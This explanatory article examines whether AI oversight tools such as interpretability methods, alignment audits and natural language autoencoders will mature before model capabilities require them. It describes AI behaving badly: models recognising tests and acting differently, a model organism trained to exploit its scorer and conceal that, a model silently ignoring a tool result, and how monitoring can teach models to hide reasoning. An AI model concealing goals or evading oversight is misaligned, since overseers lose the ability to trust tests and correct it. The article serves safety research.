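# Forecasting whether AI oversight tools will mature before the capabilities they must check

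## What it means for an oversight tool to arrive in time

In AI safety, an oversight tool is any method for finding out whether an AI model is behaving, or would behave, in ways its developers do not intend. Examples include staged tests and methods for reading the numbers inside a model. Several plans for building very capable AI safely depend on oversight tools that do not work well enough yet. The people behind these plans expect researchers to finish the tools before models become capable enough to make them necessary. This requires estimating how fast the tools will improve and how fast models will become more capable, and a plan can fail if either estimate is wrong.

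*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Interpretability is the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. Developers choose a language model's design, data and training method, but they do not write its responses the way a programmer writes a video game character's lines. Training sets billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read off how they work together. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. He worried that models amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come first, perhaps before Anthropic met its own 2027 goal for interpretability.

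The 2025 essay mostly called for faster work on the tools, along with chip export controls that might allow an extra year or two for that work. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was also asking developers to slow their work on the models, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

### Why outward behaviour is not enough

A model that is bad at arithmetic makes mistakes whether or not anyone is checking, so testers who ask enough questions will find them. Deception is harder to detect because a deceptive model gives reassuring answers. Training adds to the difficulty because developers reward responses that look right to the grader, so a model that has learned to look right under inspection earns the same reward as one that is right. Amodei compared questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something from how they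 answer but is plainly unreliable. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) illustrates the same problem with King Lear, in which two of Lear's daughters give him the answers they know he is looking for.

This argument shows that behavioural tests could miss deception, not that any model deceives. Amodei conceded in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios, and said this was because nobody could catch a model in the act. That position is hard to argue from, because people without the right tools would see the same lack of evidence whether or not the models were honest.

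Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence for one precondition of the problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models. In every model, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary conversation using activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. The classifier was only moderately good, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. For each model, a grader told to choose the lower score when in doubt found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of responses to an honesty benchmark.

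Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to read the same thing. Researchers trained one copy of the company's model Claude to turn an activation into text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so the text has to carry information about the activation. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, these readings contained signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the method sometimes invents details, so the percentages are better evidence that unstated awareness exists than of how common it is.

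*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things. A test becomes misleading when the model acts on that recognition. The same paper cites some evidence that models do this, from experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not be reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing difficulty of reliable testing before release among the main developments of the year.

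Developers examine more than a model's final answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's reasoning or actions, usually while that model is working, and flags suspect behaviour. In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has unintended goals or habits, usually before its release. They may use anything from plain conversation with the model to its internal activations.

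### From a demonstration to a mature tool

An oversight tool is mature when its users know its error rates on the models and failures it has to check, and those rates are low enough for its results to determine whether a developer releases or uses a model. Most results that reach the news fall well short of this standard, some by more than others.

The earliest stage is a laboratory demonstration. Anthropic's researchers found the internal feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in a model and amplified it, which made the model bring the bridge into unrelated conversations. They had clearly found something real, but a demonstration on a chosen example doesn't show how often the method would find a fault that nobody had pointed out beforehand. Coverage was also low. Amodei said that over 30 million features had been found in one medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model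 may contain a billion or more concepts.

The next milestone is success on a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can see whether auditors find it. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, one group taught a version of Claude that the AI system scoring its answers had 52 errors, all of them fictional, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never admit this. It also exploited the other five, which suggested a general aim of pleasing the scorer. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective, and their breakthroughs came from finding the few documents that revealed it. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, did not find the objective. A real flaw may leave no such documents. When Anthropic later ran a similar exercise with the training data withheld,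 auditors who could read activations as text succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran this kind of test on a larger scale, with 56 models, 14 hidden behaviours and an AI agent as the investigator. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best added tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue. The agent had ten guesses per run, which makes the tools look better, but it ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which probably makes them look worse. Some tools that found good evidence by themselves did not help the agent, because it neglected them, could not separate signal from noise, or did not get from the evidence to the right hypothesis. Similarly, *Analytical Methods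 for Fluid Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of diagnostic tests, argues that accuracy is not enough, because a test has to improve on the decisions doctors would have made without it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give reasons for caution about applying results on model organisms to real models. They re-examined two published sets of organisms and found that the training had often damaged the models in other ways, such as by impairing their ability to hold a normal conversation. One simple interpretability method did better on the organisms that had stayed closest to the original model, so damaged organisms can make a tool look worse than it is. Other organisms make tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models that had learned their flaw from written descriptions were much easier to audit than models that had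 learned it from examples.

A further stage is use in a real audit, which Anthropic reached with natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Reaching this stage shows that a tool has been adopted more than that it is accurate. Nobody knows the right answer in a real audit, so if the audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed a problem.

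To tell these apart, auditors need known error rates, which medicine has an established routine for measuring. *Personalized medicine using DNA biomarkers* describes how researchers first try a diagnostic test on people already known to be ill or healthy, then validate it in the setting where doctors will use it, and finally check whether patients do better. Work on model organisms corresponds to the first step. It covers only half of that step when every model has a planted flaw, as in AuditBench, because counting false alarms requires models without one. The validation step is hard to copy because AI auditors have no independent way to learn whether a model that passed had a hidden goal, whereas doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later by other means.

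The last stage has no real equivalent in medicine or ordinary engineering. NASA's technology readiness scale, which *RAIL* (2026) summarises, has nine levels, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Unlike a heat shield, a capable model might change its behaviour because engineers are inspecting it. A mature oversight tool has to stay reliable on a model that might try to defeat it, and the early signs are not encouraging. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the best tool found over 80% of flaws in the models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from examples, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared after stronger training against confession.

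Developers can also make an oversight tool less reliable by using it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that training a model on what a monitor finds in its chain of thought may teach it to hide the suspect reasoning and continue the behaviour. For this reason, Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. Training directly on its results destroys its independence, and even consulting it repeatedly during one training run gradually reduces that independence.

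### What the error rates decide

Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and a tool flags 90% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw, and the tool misses 10 of them. It flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes the other 855. So 865 models pass, 10 of them flawed, and the probability that a model that passes has the flaw is 10/865, or about 1.2%.

Suppose the tool flags only 60% of flawed models. It misses 40, and the probability that a cleared model is flawed becomes 40/895, or about 4.5%. Either result improves on the 10% risk with no tool. But over twenty releases, if the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one flawed model gets through is about 21% with the better tool and 60% with the worse one. A developer who knows that the tool "works", but not whether it catches 60% or 90% of flawed models, does not know which risk applies.

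The answer also depends on how common flaws are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a negative result can be more reassuring when a disease is rarer. If half of all models had the flaw, a model that passed the better tool's check would still have a 9.5% chance of having it. If 1% had it, the chance would be about 0.1%. Nobody has a good estimate of how common hidden goals are in AI models, and the rate may well change as models do.

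### Why "in time" is not one date

A capability threshold here means the level of ability at which a given oversight tool becomes necessary. Companies use the phrase a little differently in their safety policies, to mean a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections. Ordinary tests may be enough for a model that cannot tell a test from real use. Once it can, testers need a way to detect when the model recognizes a test without saying so. A model that works on its own for long periods needs a monitor that can keep up with it. The same tool can be early for one job and late for another. Anthropic's autoencoders write hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, for every activation they translate, which is practical in an audit but not for monitoring a model throughout its training.

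Partial tools also have some value. Amodei calls the race "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance improves the odds of finding a problem, and Bengio and colleagues describe how developers layer imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The benefit depends on whether the tools fail on the same models. Suppose a developer uses two tools like the weaker one above, each missing 40% of flawed models, and rejects any model that either one flags. If the tools' errors are independent, together they miss 16% of flawed models, and the chance that a passing model has the flaw falls from 4.5% to about 1.9%, but the developer also rejects nearly 10% of sound models. If both tools miss the same 40%, the second catches no additional flawed models. Independence is an optimistic assumption for a model that is good at hiding, because the same skill might defeat both tools.

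The required standard rises in the meantime, so a tool can be mature for one generation of models but not for the next. Heidari and colleagues cite work suggesting that larger models are more aware of being evaluated, so a tool's error rates on this year's models may not hold for next year's. The acceptable error rate also depends on how a model is used. A 1.2% chance of a hidden flaw might be acceptable in a model that drafts letters but unacceptable in one that runs a laboratory.

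It therefore makes more sense to speak of the lateness of a particular tool, meaning the time between the date when models cross its capability threshold and the later date when the tool is mature. Anyone judging a plan that depends on such tools has to estimate how likely each one is to be ready by its threshold, and then how good the plan is given those odds. That also depends on what developers and governments could do if a tool were late. For example, a developer can survive a six-month delay if it can hold a model back that long, but otherwise it may not.

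## How fast the capabilities that need checking are advancing

A forecaster needs a date for the capability threshold before estimating how late an oversight tool will be. The best-known measure of progress towards such thresholds is the time horizon, developed by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

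### Time horizons

METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success at each task length. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, the horizon is the length at which this curve passes through a chosen success rate. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon fails about half the time on 12-hour tasks and reaches 80% success only on tasks of three hours or less.

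METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later update, puts the figure for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

By early 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for METR's task set to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and for many of these METR had only guessed how long a human would need. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If horizons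 double every three and a half months, the two ends of that interval are about a year of progress apart.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

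Two reanalyses from late 2026 help show which parts of the time-horizon measure are reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. In the refit, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress through the easier range would look faster than it really was.

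In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for estimating when a threshold will be crossed, since it amounts to only about four months of growth at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger experts to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

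### Whether progress is speeding up

A steady doubling time would make forecasting fairly easy. In autumn 2026, evidence from three leading developers conflicted on whether the pace was rising.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval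 of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Readers cannot check most of the case in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

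METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where research compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI quadruples effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up about 2.1 times. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. If labour and compute both double, the rate of progress also doubles, whereas doubling labour alone would speed it up only about 1.5 times.

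The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance is the main cause of the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to work through a problem before responding. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Each company's rate has doubled once, so Anthropic's doubling may be the same effect of reasoning models, arriving later. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the public index, also found that acceleration on three of its four measures dated from the arrival of reasoning models. This is the simplest explanation of the benchmark scores alone, but METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

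The OpenAI evidence concerns pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean lower loss. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% per year before the change and 17% per year after it.

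OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the published figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But the test text is private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on other companies' models. The break may also have a mundane explanation. A commenter in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research. If so, the line is steep partly because this research was applied all at once, and it should flatten.

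Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Google made this assessment itself, whereas Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

All three results could still be right, because they cover different companies and measure different quantities. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A benchmark index can therefore jump while loss barely moves, or the reverse. Google's "end-to-end" covers the whole path from an idea to a better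 model, and a company can automate much of its coding without shortening that path much. In Tadepalli's formula, 30% more labour yields only about 16% more progress, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index.

### A check on practical work

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, so rapid progress on them might not carry over to ordinary jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure is a poor guide to current models, which have much longer time horizons.

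In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported a smaller check of this kind. They gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer to whether AI could automate Epoch was "not yet".

### The abilities that make oversight harder

A model can become much better at freelance design without becoming harder to oversee. The abilities to recognise tests, reason without visible text, and do AI research unaided matter more for estimating when the thresholds will be reached.

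Current models can probably recognise when they are being tested, judging by activation readings from Claude and the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied. Google's October report includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, so at least one developer treats these as possible sources of error in its safety tests.

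The evidence on reasoning without visible text is more indirect. A pretrained model predicts each token without first writing out any reasoning, so loss reflects what it can work out silently. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, and o3 writes a long chain of thought, which a monitor can at least try to read. OpenAI's 2026 gains in loss are harder to monitor because they improve the model before it has written anything. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, silent ability may be growing faster than those indexes indicate. Predicting code is still far from planning sabotage silently, and we can't tell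 from the loss record when a model could do that.

AI's ability to automate AI research is better documented, and assessments of it changed quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing later evidence that the model could not do research in key domains. METR thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it still rated the catastrophic risk from those models as low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

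Anthropic described how much AI was speeding up its research more cautiously in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

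The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment, but concludes from it that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold.

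Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress, which comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the difference by improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, it grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up. Cotra's final guess is about 10, since new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12. If Tadepalli is right about the extra research compute, the true figure is lower.

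These capabilities fall short of doing research unaided. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check the answer.

### When AI might do the research by itself

Simple extrapolations from recent data put full automation of AI research roughly a year away, though the people who made them do not offer them as firm predictions. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year of November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less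 than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of the company's research AI does. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading that research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of the year. Lorica reports a narrower forecast from Pachocki, who expects a possible burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

These forecasts are less independent than they appear, because the first three all rely on data from one company. The sceptics mostly dispute the extrapolation without offering a date. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. If nostalgebraist's account is right, we should expect a single doubling and have no reason to expect another. However, when recent forecasts have been wrong, they have tended to underestimate the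 speed of progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which already looked much too conservative by early March. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had also not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

How much the dispute matters depends on how much progress remains before full automation. Suppose it is the amount developers would make in four years at the 2024–2025 pace. At a steady pace twice as fast, that would take two years. If the pace started at double and doubled again every year, it would take about 15 months. An oversight tool that needs another 18 months of work would be ready six months early in the first case and about three months late in the second.

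## How far interpretability has come, and how its progress can be measured

To say that an oversight tool needs another 18 months of work, a forecaster has to know how fast it has been improving. Time horizons and benchmark indexes give a rough measure of progress in capabilities. But interpretability researchers have produced a series of quite different methods since 2023, and no single scale covers them all.

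### Sparse autoencoders and their successors

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and one number on its own rarely stands for one idea. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning particular weighted combinations of the numbers, that do. In 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, invented the sparse autoencoder for this purpose, as agarriga recounts in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. It approximates an activation h as

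h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, or feature, and nearly all of the weights a are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this method.

Features let researchers describe a model's internals without choosing the concepts in advance, but there is no list of the model's true concepts to check the features against. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested features on a task that is useful in itself, detecting harmful requests. They compared them with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected features to do better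 on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in its training data.

The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's safeguards), and the test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the test set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information about harmful intent.

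Sparse autoencoder features helped Smith and colleagues spot formatting quirks that revealed which training prompts were harmful. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on tasks of this kind with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expected the method to be useful for exploring strange behaviour.

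Circuit tracing goes further by linking features into an account of how a model produced a particular response. Researchers draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool. Testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before calling the tool, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92". This explains the answer well, but each graph covers only one answer, so an auditor has to know which answer looks suspicious before drawing one. The graph also cannot include a concept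 that the autoencoder missed.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation in plain words, so they aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. An oracle might be asked, for example, whether a model represents its situation as a test. Researchers can train oracles only on activations for which they already know the right answer, which limits the training to fairly narrow material. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question itself, without reading anything from the activation.

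By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up reverse-engineering whole models as its main aim and said it was disappointed with progress on that work, including its own. The team now picks a concrete task that stands in for a safety goal, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism, and tries the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team lead Neel Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which steering (adding a direction to a model's activations) was more effective than more complex methods.

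Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for studying worrying transcripts but unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern things like syntax. The company's newer method is easier to read.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder contains two copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Researchers run ordinary text through the original model and record its activations at one layer, or stage of processing. The verbalizer receives one of these activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

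The training signal is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its output towards h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

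Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and reconstructing every activation perfectly would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text did not account for 20% to 40% of the variation.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned to gibberish while the score rose. The researchers now begin by training both models on summaries written by Claude, which gets the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 and teaches the verbalizer to write normal sentences. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

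Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the explanations of its activation at the end of the first line were already about rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

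The method has been most useful for suggesting what to check. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and they found some.

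### Testing for unstated evaluation awareness

Nobody can directly check what a model believed about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated an explanation for each token, and had an AI grader look for signs that the model recognised a test. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if the grader flagged at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

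The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with real coding sessions, in which the grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. With such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. But both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so they are not the worst kind of false alarm, and the rate in ordinary Claude conversations was under 1%.

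Better evidence comes from two experiments that should have changed the model's belief. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use lowered the measure or left it unchanged every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

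The readings also missed suspicions that the model had stated outright. On a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. The readings covered only fifty of several thousand tokens and usually missed the passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even explanations of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of that suspicion.

The researchers warn that the measure is not calibrated. In the coding test where it was 16%, sampling 200 tokens per transcript would have raised it to about 50% if tokens were flagged independently. They probably aren't, but the percentage still depends on how many tokens are sampled as well as on the model. Developers can use it to rank tests against each other, but not to estimate how often a model detects that it is being tested.

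### Auditing a model organism

The other main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 exercise, which was to exploit supposed errors in the AI system that scores its answers. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model using various sets of tools and wrote a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. The report had to establish that the model knew about its scorer's biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

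In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, read the activations, and found explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models. Anthropic reported that this worked in 12% to 15% of runs without the training data, compared with under 3% for other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. They revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

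A success rate of 13% is low, but a developer could run the agent more than once. If runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. The developer would then need to recognise the correct report among the ten. The experiment had only one target, so it cannot show how often the same agent would write an equally convincing report about a model with no hidden motive.

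The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The autoencoder in this audit read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same organism had found a feature for reward-model bias. Versions that read a layer two thirds of the way through, as in the researchers' other evaluations, identified specific biases but never the underlying concept. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to help them choose the right layer. Reading every layer would take a lot of compute, since each explanation is about 500 tokens long and the method already becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

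### Why the reconstruction score is not a measure of progress

The fraction of variance explained rises steadily during training, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps, which would make it convenient for forecasting. But as it rose, the share of false claims in the explanations stayed about the same and the writing got worse. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers know this because they can compare claims about the text with the text itself, but they have no equivalent check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor needs.

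Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective is the problem. A description can pick something out and still be wrong about it. "The man drinking a martini" may lead you to the right guest at a party even if his glass holds only water. Similarly, a false explanation can let the reconstructor produce the right activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges each claim in an explanation separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

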